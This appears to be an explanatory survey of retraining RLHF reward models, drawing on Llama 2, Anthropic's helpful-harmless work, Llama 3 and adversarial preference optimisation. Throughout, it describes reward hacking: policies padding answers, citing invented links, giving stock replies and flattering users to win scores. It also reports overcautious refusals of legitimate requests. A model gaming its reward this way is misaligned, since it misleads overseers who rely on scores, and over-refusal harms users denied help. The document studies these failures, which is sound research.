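# Reported results from retraining reward models against the language models they train

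## Reward models, their exploits, and the purpose of retraining

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, meant to track how highly people would rate the response. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a language model that only continues text into one that answers requests well. People are too slow and expensive to grade every response a model produces during training, so they compare a limited number of responses and developers train the reward model on their choices. Its scores are then used in place of human ratings.

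A reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judgment. A language model that trains for long enough on the reward model's score tends to drift towards responses that score well without being better. A common remedy is to collect new human judgments on those responses and retrain the reward model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) write that retraining could solve the problem, only postpone it, or start a cycle in which it keeps coming back in other forms.

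### From pairs of responses to a score

Annotators usually compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, rather than scoring each response. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Deciphered* that this takes less effort than assigning a precise score and leaves less room for inconsistency. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used such choices to train a scorer. They took a language model that could already summarise Reddit posts, added a final layer that outputs one number, and trained the model to give the preferred summary the higher number.

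The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss on one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator really made:

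$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

Suppose the annotator chose A, and the reward model currently scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The difference is 1, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.27 and the loss would rise to 1.31. Training pushes the difference up with a strength equal to one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.27 for the correct ranking and 0.73 for the swapped one, so wrongly ranked pairs change the model most. Once the difference reaches 3, the loss is only 0.05 and further training on the pair has little effect.

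The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. For this reason, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, shifts the scores so that human-written answers average zero. Raw scores from two reward models can't be compared directly, so a language model that scores 3 under last month's reward model and 4 under this month's has not necessarily improved.

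Reward models predict human preferences about as well as one could hope on familiar material, but they are less reliable on unfamiliar material. The InstructGPT contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on the rankings of four groups of annotators predicted the choices of a fifth group with 69.6% accuracy.

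### Training on the score

The language model under training is the policy. Its version after supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates good answers, and before any training on rewards is the starting model. During reinforcement learning the policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers with its own parameters frozen, and an algorithm raises the probability of whatever scored well. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which works by many small updates. Developers typically subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a current textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives the objective in much the form that Stiennon and colleagues used:

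$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

Here x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy π wrote, and the logarithm compares how likely y is under the policy with how likely it was under the starting model. Averaged over the policy's responses, that logarithm is the KL distance (Kullback-Leibler divergence), in units called nats. The coefficient β sets its price. At the 0.04 that Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, chose for their standard runs, a distance of 10 nats costs 0.4 points of reward. At the 0.0001 of Wolf and colleagues it costs a thousandth of a point, so the penalty hardly binds. (Reward scales differ between projects, so the comparison is rough.)

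According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response and keeps its responses close to those the reward model learned from. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the optimal policy under this objective, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescales. Nobody can compute this exactly over all possible texts, but the formula shows the penalty's limits. If β is 0.04 and the reward model overrates one response by 0.1, that response becomes about twelve times as likely as it should be, relative to correctly scored ones. The penalty grows with the policy's distance from the starting model, whether the policy moved towards better answers or overrated ones. In the simulated setting of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the penalty had the same effect as stopping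 training early and did not improve the quality reached at a given KL distance, though that result may be sensitive to training settings.

Rejection sampling, or best-of-n sampling, does not use reinforcement learning. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores them and selects the best. Developers can give that response to the user or fine-tune the policy on many responses selected this way. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) gives the KL distance of the selected responses from the original policy as log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.8 nats for 16 candidates and 8.4 nats for 12,500, the most the paper used. The paper's PPO runs reached 150 nats, and a few went further, although it calculates distance differently for the two methods. Rejection sampling therefore optimizes less strongly against the reward model.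 It still selects for the reward model's mistakes, because adding candidates makes it more likely that the winner is a response the reward model overrates.

### Why the score stops tracking quality

The reward model is trained on comparisons of responses from an earlier policy. Dong and colleagues explain that most of these early responses are mediocre, so the reward model becomes accurate at telling mediocre responses apart. As the policy improves, it begins to write responses of a kind that was rare or absent in the reward model's training data, a change called distribution shift, and the reward model's scores for these responses are no longer reliable.

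More generally, Chaudhari and colleagues note that annotators see only a tiny fraction of possible prompts and responses. Many different scoring functions fit their choices perfectly well, and almost all of those functions are wrong elsewhere. Random errors might do little harm if the policy encountered them at random, but training raises the probability of high-scoring responses, including those whose scores are too high. An exploit is a kind of response that the reward model scores high but the intended standard would score low.

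Longer answers are the best-studied exploit. Singhal and colleagues trained a policy on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons between answers to open-ended questions, and the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word pieces). They sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bin, which showed that only 2% of the reward gain came from something other than length. That figure is based on few answers, because the old and new lengths barely overlapped, but the share was still only 15% in a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept answers shorter. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, it was 53%. They then trained a policy with length as the only reward, up to a target. On WebGPT, this policy won 56% of comparisons against the starting model, while the policy trained with the reward model won 58%.

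This evidence calls for caution, because a longer answer can be more informative and, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, the judges in those comparisons were language models, which may favour length. Length becomes an exploit when padding raises the score. The exploit is also hard to train away. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers did not win more often, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is close to chance. On a set of synthetic conversations, the same balancing barely changed the correlation.

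Overoptimisation is the overall effect of exploits on a training run. The reward model's score rises more or less throughout, while true quality rises for a while, then stalls and often begins to fall. The score itself doesn't show when quality stops improving. Coste and colleagues describe this pattern as the usual course of training against a fixed reward model.

### The retraining loop

If the scorer fails because its data are out of date, the obvious repair is newer data. One round of retraining goes as follows:

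1. The current policy writes two or more responses to each prompt in a set.
2. Annotators pick the better response in each pair. In simulations a larger reward model, known as the gold reward model, takes their place.
3. Developers update the reward model on the new comparisons.
4. They train the policy on the updated reward model's score, and the resulting policy supplies the responses for the next round.

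The responses should come from the current policy, or at least from a closely related model. Dong and colleagues found an average KL divergence of 456 nats between Google's 7-billion-parameter and 2-billion-parameter Gemma models, so a reward model trained on comparisons of one model's answers may learn little about the other's. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls data from the current policy "on-policy" and treats the need for it as a working assumption of the field, while acknowledging that there is little public documentation.

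In early projects, this loop was less tidy in practice than the papers' descriptions of it. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between sending out large batches for comparison and retraining on everything collected so far, but they also changed their procedures along the way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* says that the steps "can be iterated continuously" but reports that most of its comparisons came from the supervised models, with only some from policies trained on rewards. Cost is part of the reason. According to Lambert, vendors deliver human labels in weekly batches, a typical contract runs for about six weeks, and buyers hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth. The number of rounds may therefore depend as much on the purchasing schedule as on any measurement.

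Projects that retrain their reward models can still differ considerably, because each round involves several decisions, such as which data to use. Developers can train the reward model on only the newest comparisons, on all comparisons from all rounds, or on a fixed-size sample from each round. Using only the newest comparisons takes little compute and covers the policy's current behavior, but they may contain no examples of an earlier exploit, and nothing then stops the reward model from rewarding it again. Using all comparisons guards against this, but training takes more compute with every round.

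Each round of retraining can start from a fixed checkpoint or from the previous round's reward model. Wolf and colleagues start from the same checkpoint every time, so information about earlier rounds can reach the new model only through the data. Continuing from the previous model takes less compute and presumably carries over its mistakes as well as what it learned correctly. Another option is to keep the reward models from several rounds and give the policy their average or lowest score.

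Each round of policy training can also either restart from the original starting model or continue from the previous round's policy. Restarting discards both the gains and the faults learned in the previous round. Continuing keeps both, and Wolf and colleagues warn that after several rounds the outputs may have lost so much variety that little is left to optimise. If each round measures the KL penalty from the policy it began with, continuing can also move the policy far from the original model through a series of steps that each incur only a small penalty. A compromise is to begin each round with weights between those the policy had at the start and end of the previous round.

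A method can be called "iterative" even if its reward model is never retrained. Dong and colleagues could not collect human feedback in every round, so they trained their reward model once, on public preference datasets. In each round, the newest policy writes fresh responses, the same reward model labels them, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs. This may well produce a better policy, because the training pairs stay close to what the policy now writes, but it cannot correct the reward model's errors. If the reward model overrates padded answers in the first round, it will still overrate them in the last, after the policy has had several more rounds to learn to pad.

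### What "exploits diminished" can mean

When a group does retrain its reward model and reports that exploits diminished, the claim may be any of these:

- Known exploits no longer work. Someone kept the padded answers that fooled the old reward model, scored them with the new one, and saw the scores drop.
- New exploits are harder to find. Someone searched for overrated responses with the same effort before and after retraining, and the later search came back with fewer.
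- The same amount of optimisation opens a smaller gap between score and quality. Someone trained a policy against each round's reward model to the same KL distance, and the later scores were closer to an independent measure of quality.

One of these claims can be well supported while another is false. A reward model that has learned to penalize padding may still overrate a confident tone, so every saved exploit fails but a fresh search finds new ones as easily as before. The average gap can shrink while a few responses remain badly overrated, too rare for an ordinary training run to reach but easy for a dedicated search to find. Wolf and colleagues similarly object that comparing mean scores can hide disagreement among the highest-scoring responses, where it affects the policy most. A search may also fail only because the searcher was weak. Measuring the gap requires a judge of quality separate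 from the reward model, which in practice means paying people again or simulating them.

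## Retraining on fresh human comparisons in Llama 2 and similar projects

Llama 2 is a family of language models that Meta released openly in 2023, the largest with 70 billion parameters. While turning it into a chat assistant, Meta collected human comparisons in 14 weekly batches and kept retraining its reward models on them. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *LLAMA 2* that their reward scores did not drift away from human judgment, and suggest that the repeated updates may be why. Their data offer some support for the lack of drift, but they describe no experiment that could test whether the updates caused it.

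### How a round worked

Meta first had annotators write example answers for the policy to imitate, and stopped after 27,540 of them. In a check of 180 examples, the policy's own answers were often as good as the handwritten ones, so Meta shifted its effort to comparisons. An annotator wrote a prompt, read two responses, picked the better one, and recorded whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or too close to the other to be sure. To get varied pairs, Meta drew the two responses from different variants of the model and changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is.

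Before training each new version of the policy, Meta collected comparisons of responses from the latest version. It did this to limit distribution shift, which can quickly make a reward model less accurate. Touvron and colleagues cite earlier work for that claim and don't report how much accuracy their own reward models lost.

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two aims can conflict, as when a user asks for instructions for making a bomb. Both started from checkpoints of the chat model, because a reward model with less knowledge than the policy might favour invented facts. During PPO, the reward was the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. At that threshold the safety model flagged 55% of the unsafe responses in Meta's test set, so an unsafe answer to an untagged prompt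 could well be scored on helpfulness alone.

Meta modified the Bradley-Terry loss by subtracting a margin from the difference between the two responses' scores. The margin was larger when one response was clearly better than when it was only slightly better, so the reward model had to score the clearer pairs further apart. With the larger of the two sets of margins Meta tested, accuracy on the clearest helpfulness pairs rose from 79.1% to 80.7%. The margin also pushed scores towards the extremes, and Touvron and colleagues warn that PPO can be sensitive to such a change in the reward distribution. For the safety model, Meta also added an auxiliary loss that trained it to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. This raised the share of unsafe responses it caught at a threshold of 0.5 from 73.0% to 90.4%.

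Meta trained five successive versions of the policy, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, each starting again from the base model. Until V4 it used only rejection sampling, and after that it also ran PPO on the rejection-sampling checkpoint. For rejection sampling, the 70-billion-parameter model generated candidate responses and the best reward model available at the time selected among them. Meta trained the smaller models on the selected responses.

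The order of the two methods affects what the results can show, because rejection sampling optimizes much less strongly against a reward model than PPO does. Meta's plots of reward against the number of candidates stop at 100, which corresponds to a KL distance of only 3.6 nats by the formula for best-of-n sampling. Each round drew its candidates from the latest policy, so the effect of selection accumulated. Even so, for most of the project, training had limited opportunity to exploit the reward models' errors. Meta ran PPO for 200 to 400 iterations with a KL penalty and used evaluations on held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

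### What changed from batch to batch

The appendix to the Llama 2 paper lists every batch. Four of the 14 show the trend:

| Batch | Comparisons | Turns per dialogue | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 4.4 | 159 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 3.7 | 163 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 3.7 | 230 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 4.3 | 259 |

The batches total 1,418,091 comparisons. Later batches were larger because Meta added annotators and the annotators became faster. The first seven batches contain a fifth of the total and the last two almost a third, so a reward model trained on everything collected so far learned mostly from comparisons of recent policies' outputs, without special weighting.

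The comparisons also became harder. Meta asked annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to complex ones. When it sampled responses to each batch's prompts and scored them with a reward model, the scores fell over the batches, which Touvron and colleagues take as a sign of harder prompts. Near-ties became much more common, since two responses from a good policy are harder to tell apart than two from a mediocre one. A reward model could therefore improve from one batch to the next and still rank a smaller share of the new pairs correctly.

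Responses grew 63% longer between the first batch and the last. Touvron and colleagues attributed the growing length of their examples to a deliberate increase in multi-turn conversations, but the average number of turns was almost the same at the end as at the start. Harder prompts may have needed longer answers. The policy may also have learned that longer responses get higher rewards, as the policies of Singhal and colleagues did, and the batch statistics can't separate the two explanations. In the final human evaluation, Meta saw no trend in its win rate against ChatGPT as the combined length of prompt and response increased. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the reward model favored longer responses.

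### How well the reward models predicted choices

Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch and pooled them into test sets. The final helpfulness model agreed with the annotators on 63.2% of helpfulness pairs, and the final safety model on 64.5% of safety pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Near-ties lowered these averages. When annotators had marked a response as significantly better, the helpfulness model agreed 80.7% of the time and the safety model 94.3%. On the closest pairs, agreement was 54.7% and 55.3%. GPT-4, prompted to choose the better answer, agreed with the annotators on 58.6% of the helpfulness set and 58.1% of the safety set.

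The helpfulness model was more accurate on other developers' comparisons than on Meta's own, scoring 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80.0% on a Stanford collection. Meta's pairs were probably harder to judge. The model had also trained on open datasets of this kind, so the higher scores do not show that it would accurately judge responses from an unfamiliar policy.

To see what the weekly data contributed, Meta trained reward models of several sizes on growing amounts of it. Accuracy rose with the amount of data and had not levelled off when the project stopped collecting it, so Touvron and colleagues expected more annotation to help. They also argue that, other things being equal, improving the reward model directly improves the policy. This is plausible for ordinary responses, but a reward model can become more accurate on ordinary pairs and still reward a rare exploit.

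### Whether scores and quality came apart

At each round, Meta trained several candidate policies and chose among them by their scores from the latest reward models. Human evaluators later judged the major versions. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge the risk of relying so heavily on reward models, citing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They describe several checks.

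To check the Llama 2 reward models, Meta had three annotators rate each answer in a test set on a seven-point scale, then plotted the average reward score against the rating, separately for helpfulness and safety. Touvron and colleagues concluded from the plot that the reward models were well calibrated overall. A plot of averages is a reasonable test of whether better answers tend to score higher, but a weak test for exploits, because an average can hide a few badly overrated answers. The plot also covers only one point in time, so it can't show whether calibration improved as Meta updated the models.

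Meta also checked the policy with a more general reward model, trained on a range of open preference datasets. If the policy had learned to exploit Meta's own reward models, its scores from them should have kept rising while its scores from the general model stalled. Touvron and colleagues write that they had "not yet observed any such divergence" and hypothesise that iterative updates may be helping to prevent it.

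Win rates against ChatGPT roughly show how far different judges agreed. When scored by Meta's own reward models, Llama 2's chat version won more than half of the comparisons on both helpfulness and safety after V3. Its lead was smaller with GPT-4 as the judge, but the last version still had a win rate above 60%. Human raters found the two nearly equal. Over about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, the largest model won 36%, tied 31.5% and so lost 32.5%, which is a win rate of 53% without the ties.

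Overoptimisation may not fully explain the drop from the reward models to the human raters, because the judges saw different prompts and the human result depends on details of the set-up. When Meta removed the system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) from ChatGPT, Llama 2's share of wins rose from 36% to 44%. Agreement among raters was also modest, and towards the low end for the comparison with ChatGPT. The published human ratings are for the finished models, so they provide little evidence of a trend over the five versions. Meta could have measured one, because it put responses from the new and the previous policy side by side in the next week's annotation. Touvron and colleagues describe this as a check against regressions, but their version-by-version curves come from the reward models and GPT-4.

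Even if reward scores kept tracking quality, retraining is only one possible cause. To isolate its effect, Meta would have needed a second run, identical except that Meta never updated the reward model. Touvron and colleagues kept open datasets in the training mix partly because these might prevent reward hacking (their term for a policy inflating its score by exploiting the reward model's weaknesses), and they found the KL penalty useful for the same purpose. The long reliance on rejection sampling may also have helped. With all of these in place, scores and quality might not have diverged even with a frozen reward model.

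The general reward model was also not fully independent of Meta's two reward models. Meta trained its helpfulness model on all of its helpfulness comparisons plus an equal amount of other data, drawn from its safety comparisons and from open datasets. It trained its safety model on Anthropic's open harmlessness data as well as its own. The general model could still expose an error that came only from Meta's annotators, whose comparisons it had not seen. But if the people behind the open datasets overrated long or confident answers, all three models could have learned to do the same, and their scores would have risen together on padded answers.

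Touvron and colleagues do not count exploits of the reward models. Their closest evidence comes from red teaming, in which more than 350 people tried to make the policy produce unsafe responses. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of successful prompts per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. On average, each new candidate model also resisted 90% of the prompts that had succeeded in the previous exercise. Testing both new and known attacks is the right approach, but these results measure the policy, not the reward model. A policy can become safer by imitating better demonstrations, and Meta used the red-team data for fine-tuning as well as for feedback training, so we can't tell from the decline whether the safety reward model had fewer errors to exploit.

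In a side experiment, Meta trained six variants of the model with between none and all of its safety data. The average helpfulness reward score stayed constant as the safety data increased, but people who used the models noticed that some answers had become overcautious. Meta then trained a classifier to detect refusals of legitimate requests and found that they became more frequent with more safety data. They remained very rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, which is too few to change the average score much. They were much more common on 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack".

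### The version that forgot how to rhyme

Up to and including V3, Meta fine-tuned each version of the Llama 2 chat model only on responses from the version before it. Performance kept improving overall, but V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. Meta's researchers noticed this by reading outputs.

Each version started from the base model, so V3 could learn V1's skills only to the extent that they appeared in V2's selected answers. If those answers contained few good rhymes, V3 had little to learn from. In later rounds, Meta also used the best responses from all earlier versions. Touvron and colleagues say this solved the problem and considerably improved performance, but they give no figures.

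It is unclear whether the lost rhymes involved an exploit. The reward model may have scored poems with poor rhymes too high, or it may have scored them correctly while V2 produced nothing better to select. The remedy suggests the second explanation, because Meta changed which responses the policy learned from and does not mention correcting the reward model. The remedy is also separate from the question of whether the reward model should keep old comparisons, which Wolf and colleagues, among others, have since studied in controlled simulations. The episode shows that forgetting can occur even when the reward model has all the data from earlier rounds.

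### Separating fresh data from more data

Anthropic had tried weekly updates a year before Llama 2, and it ran a comparison of the kind that Meta's paper lacks. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with a 52-billion-parameter model and choose between two responses at each turn. The helpfulness data came in three stages:

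- 44,000 comparisons of responses from the original model, which had not yet trained on any human preferences.
- 52,000 comparisons in which an early reward model had selected the responses, usually from 16 candidates.
- 22,000 comparisons of responses from policies trained with PPO, which Anthropic replaced roughly every week for about five weeks.

In the last stage, which the paper calls online training, Anthropic repeatedly mixed new comparisons with the old ones and trained new reward models and policies. Bai and colleagues had found their reward models became less reliable at high scores, and blamed a shortage of high-scoring responses in the data. A policy trained to score well would produce more of these responses. Because a trained policy's answers tend to become less varied, Anthropic gave crowdworkers policies from several stages of training at the same time.

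The crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies to earlier ones, but the newer policies also benefited from about 20% more comparisons and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore trained two reward models on datasets of similar size, one containing the 44,000 original comparisons and the other an even mixture of about 15,000 comparisons from each stage. They then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the mixture at various points in training.

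This is the closest any of these projects came to a frozen control, and it is good evidence that comparisons of newer responses are more useful than the same number of comparisons of old ones. It does not isolate the effect of the weekly updates, because a third of the mixture came from the rejection-sampling stage. Bai and colleagues also think the quality of their workforce probably improved during the project, so the newer comparisons may have had better labels as well as better responses. Finally, the outcome was overall preference, which could have improved even if every exploit remained open, because the reward model trained on the mixture may have learned finer distinctions among good answers.

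The final reward model was 74% accurate on held-out pairs from the first stage, 70% on pairs from the second and 67% on pairs from the online stage. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of telling good responses apart, which is plausible given the growing share of near-ties in Meta's data. But a reward model that was falling behind its policy would produce the same pattern.

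To look for overoptimisation without paying for more human judgments, Bai and colleagues split the comparisons from their first two stages in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy on the scores of one, the training reward model, and used the other, the test reward model, to score the policy as it trained. The two sets of scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the training reward model gave higher scores, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that model. Larger reward models were more robust to this than smaller ones.

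The same crowdworkers judged the same kinds of response in both halves of the data, so the two reward models could share errors. Bai and colleagues call the test inconclusive for this reason, and the gap between the models is best read as a minimum. These runs also limited responses to 32 tokens, a quarter of the limit elsewhere in the project, which left almost no room for padding. The experiment used only data from before the weekly updates, so it gives only a starting value for the gap.

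Anthropic did collect human judgments of the final online policies. Bai and colleagues converted the reward model's scores into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, and compared them with ratings calculated from crowdworkers' choices. The reward model substantially overestimated how much the policies had improved. Part of the discrepancy came from how Anthropic had measured the scores. During training, the policy wrote a single reply at the end of a conversation that other models had produced, whereas in the crowdworker tests the policies wrote every reply. When Bai and colleagues scored the crowdworkers' actual conversations instead, much but not all of the gap disappeared.

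Weekly updating therefore did not prevent a divergence at Anthropic, which counts against a strong version of Meta's hypothesis. The projects differed in ways that could explain the opposite results. Anthropic used PPO throughout the online stage, with a KL penalty so small that Bai and colleagues suspect it was unnecessary, and compared scores with human choices at many points along a training run. Meta optimised more gently for most of its project and looked for divergence mainly with another reward model. Updating may still have narrowed Anthropic's gap, but the human comparison covers only policies from the end of the process. Dong and colleagues credit both projects with showing that repeated rounds can improve a model considerably. People outside the companies cannot easily run the missing controls because, as Dong and colleagues note, the data, models and training details are not fully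 available to outsiders.

### Faults that new comparisons did not reach

Some of the reward model errors that language models exploit come from the annotators' choices. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check facts, and they often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work. A reward model trained on such choices will overrate invented links, and new comparisons from the same people will reinforce the error. In a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, so the crowdworkers' choices were an imperfect guide to what the company wanted.

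At an earlier stage of Anthropic's project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues trace this to the instructions for the safety data, which had crowdworkers pick the more harmful of two responses. The reward model therefore learned what to avoid but very little about what a good answer to a delicate question looks like, and a stock reply was enough for a high score. Anthropic partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in the policy's training. The weekly updates could hardly have improved the reward model's judgment of responses to harmful requests, because the online data contained no safety comparisons. Bai and colleagues planned to change the instructions so that crowdworkers would choose the best response.

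Meta found similar habits in Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the early rounds produced training data with too many emojis and exclamation marks and an overly apologetic tone. Most of that data consisted of model outputs, many of which a reward model had selected. The reward model may have scored these habits highly or merely failed to penalise them. Meta removed or edited the offending examples with hand-written rules and limited the share of examples with phrases such as "I apologize", rather than waiting for new comparisons to correct the reward model.

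### Repeated rounds after Llama 2

Llama 3 went through six rounds, each with new human comparisons and new synthetic data from the latest models. Meta made the prompts more complex as the policy improved and let annotators edit the response they had chosen, so some prompts had three responses, ranked edited, chosen and rejected. Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data then available. It dropped the margin from the loss because the benefit had shrunk as the data grew, and it discarded every pair whose responses annotators had found similar. Discarding these pairs removed noisy labels. If near-ties became more common over the rounds, as they had in Llama 2, it also removed a growing share of the comparisons between the best responses, where a reward model has the most trouble.

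The reward model had a smaller role in Llama 3 than in Llama 2. Meta replaced PPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of responses without a reward model, because DPO took less compute and worked better in Meta's tests. Meta ran DPO mainly on the newest comparisons so that the training data stayed close to what the current policy wrote. It used the reward model to select the best of typically 10 to 30 candidate responses for fine-tuning. Each selection moved the distribution of responses a KL distance of 1.4 to 2.4 nats from the policy that generated them.

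The reward model also helped filter the fine-tuning data. Meta kept an example if the reward model scored it in the top quarter or if a version of Llama 3, used as a judge, gave it full marks. The two models' ratings often differed, and Meta found that keeping examples that met either criterion recovered the most good ones. This rule also lets in examples that only one of the models overrates. In describing the six rounds, the paper does not report how often this happened or whether exploits became rarer, and it explains the number of rounds only as following Llama 2.

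More recent sources describe repeated updating as normal but give no results on how it affects exploits. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for example, states that production systems rarely run the pipeline only once and that developers keep updating their preference data and reward models.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) examines which responses people should label. Weekly batches like Llama 2's consist of ordinary samples from the current policies, and the paper notes that this kind of sampling fails when a grader is wrong only about a rare set of outputs. If an exploit occurs in one response out of 100,000, even Llama 2's largest batch, with about half a million responses, would contain around five examples. Further optimisation could then make the exploit common before the next batch arrives. The paper instead proposes envelope sampling, which selects outputs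 for experts to label with the aim of limiting how much a grader's errors could worsen the trained policy. In experiments on clinical notes and on a controlled test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), correcting a language-model judge with labels on these outputs reduced reward hacking, while labels on the base model's ordinary outputs did not.

Some developers now collect no new human labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a chat model, trains the policy on scores from an existing open reward model, with a penalty on length. The reward model stays fixed while the policy generates new responses throughout training.

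## Retraining without new human labels

New human comparisons, like those Meta collected weekly for Llama 2, are slow and expensive to gather. Several groups have tried to keep the reward model up to date without them, using other sources of information about the policy's latest outputs. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Cheng et al., 2023) used reference answers that a stronger language model had written in advance. Others reused the original human comparisons or had the policy judge its own responses.

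### A game between the reward model and the policy

Adversarial preference optimization borrows its structure from generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce fake data and another learns to tell the fakes from real examples. Here the policy produces the responses, and the reward model learns to score the reference answers above them. The objective is

$$\min_{r}\,\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{reference}}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

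$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}\big[P\,\|\,Q_r\big]<\eta_2,\qquad \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}\big]<\eta_1$$

The two averages are the reward model's mean scores for the policy's responses and for the reference answers. P is the probability that people prefer one response to another, and Q_r is the reward model's prediction of that probability, calculated with the Bradley-Terry formula. The constraint on Q_r keeps those predictions close to human choices. Without it, the reward model could widen the gap between the averages by using any feature that separates the policy's responses from the reference answers, even one that people don't care about. The constraint on π acts as the usual KL penalty.

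Nobody can compute P, but the human comparisons are samples from it. The KL divergence from P to Q_r is a constant plus the average of −log Q_r over human choices, and that average is the ordinary loss on human pairs. The constraint therefore becomes a second loss term with a weight β₂. Cheng and colleagues also replaced the raw gap in scores, which can grow without limit, with the Bradley-Terry loss to make training more stable. The loss they used in practice is

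$$-\log\sigma\big(r(\text{reference})-r(\text{policy sample})\big)\;-\;\beta_2\,\log\sigma\big(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

averaged over the reference pairs and the human pairs respectively. They found that β₂ had to be fairly large, or the reward model overfitted to the reference pairs.

The quality of the reference answers is also a limit, because the loss trains the reward model to score the policy's answer below the reference even when the policy's answer is better. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) points out the same limit in SPIN, a related method that always treats a human-written answer as preferred.

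### One round

The data came from the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic had released. Cheng and colleagues split the 86,000 training queries into 20,000 for the reward model and 66,000 for the policy, and asked GPT-4 to answer the 20,000. Their starting models were Stanford's Alpaca, which has 7 billion parameters, and Alpaca2, their own version of it built on Llama 2. A round went as follows:

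1. The current policy answered the 20,000 reward-model queries.
2. Each response went into a pair with GPT-4's answer to the same query, with GPT-4's answer always marked as preferred.
3. The researchers trained a new reward model, starting from the LLaMA base model, on these pairs and on the human comparisons for the same 20,000 queries.
4. The policy wrote four responses to each of the 66,000 policy queries, and the new reward model scored them.
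5. The researchers updated the policy on the scored responses, using rejection sampling, DPO or RRHF. (RRHF penalises the policy when it gives a lower-scoring response a higher probability than a better one, and also trains it to imitate the best.)

Only the policy's responses changed from round to round. The human comparisons and GPT-4's answers stayed the same.

Some of the reference answers did not come from GPT-4. Anthropic's data includes many deliberately harmful prompts, and about 5,000 requests failed because they violated OpenAI's content policy. For these, Cheng and colleagues used a refusal chosen at random from a few they had written. When GPT-4 replied with a bare refusal, they asked it "why?" to get a fuller one. For 1,700 queries that still had no reply, they used the better response from Anthropic's data.

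Up to a quarter of the reference answers may therefore be copies of a few stock texts, which a reward model can recognise from the opening words. A policy that learned the same wording could score well on a sensitive prompt even when a refusal was inappropriate. Anthropic's early policies had a similar fault, giving stock advice to seek therapy, but the paper does not report whether the fault occurred here.

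### Results over three rounds

| Reward model | Preference accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (human pairs only) | 63.04% | 0.019 |
| Round 1 | 66.73% | 0.033 |
| Round 2 | 67.07% | 0.025 |
| Round 3 | 67.56% | 0.031 |

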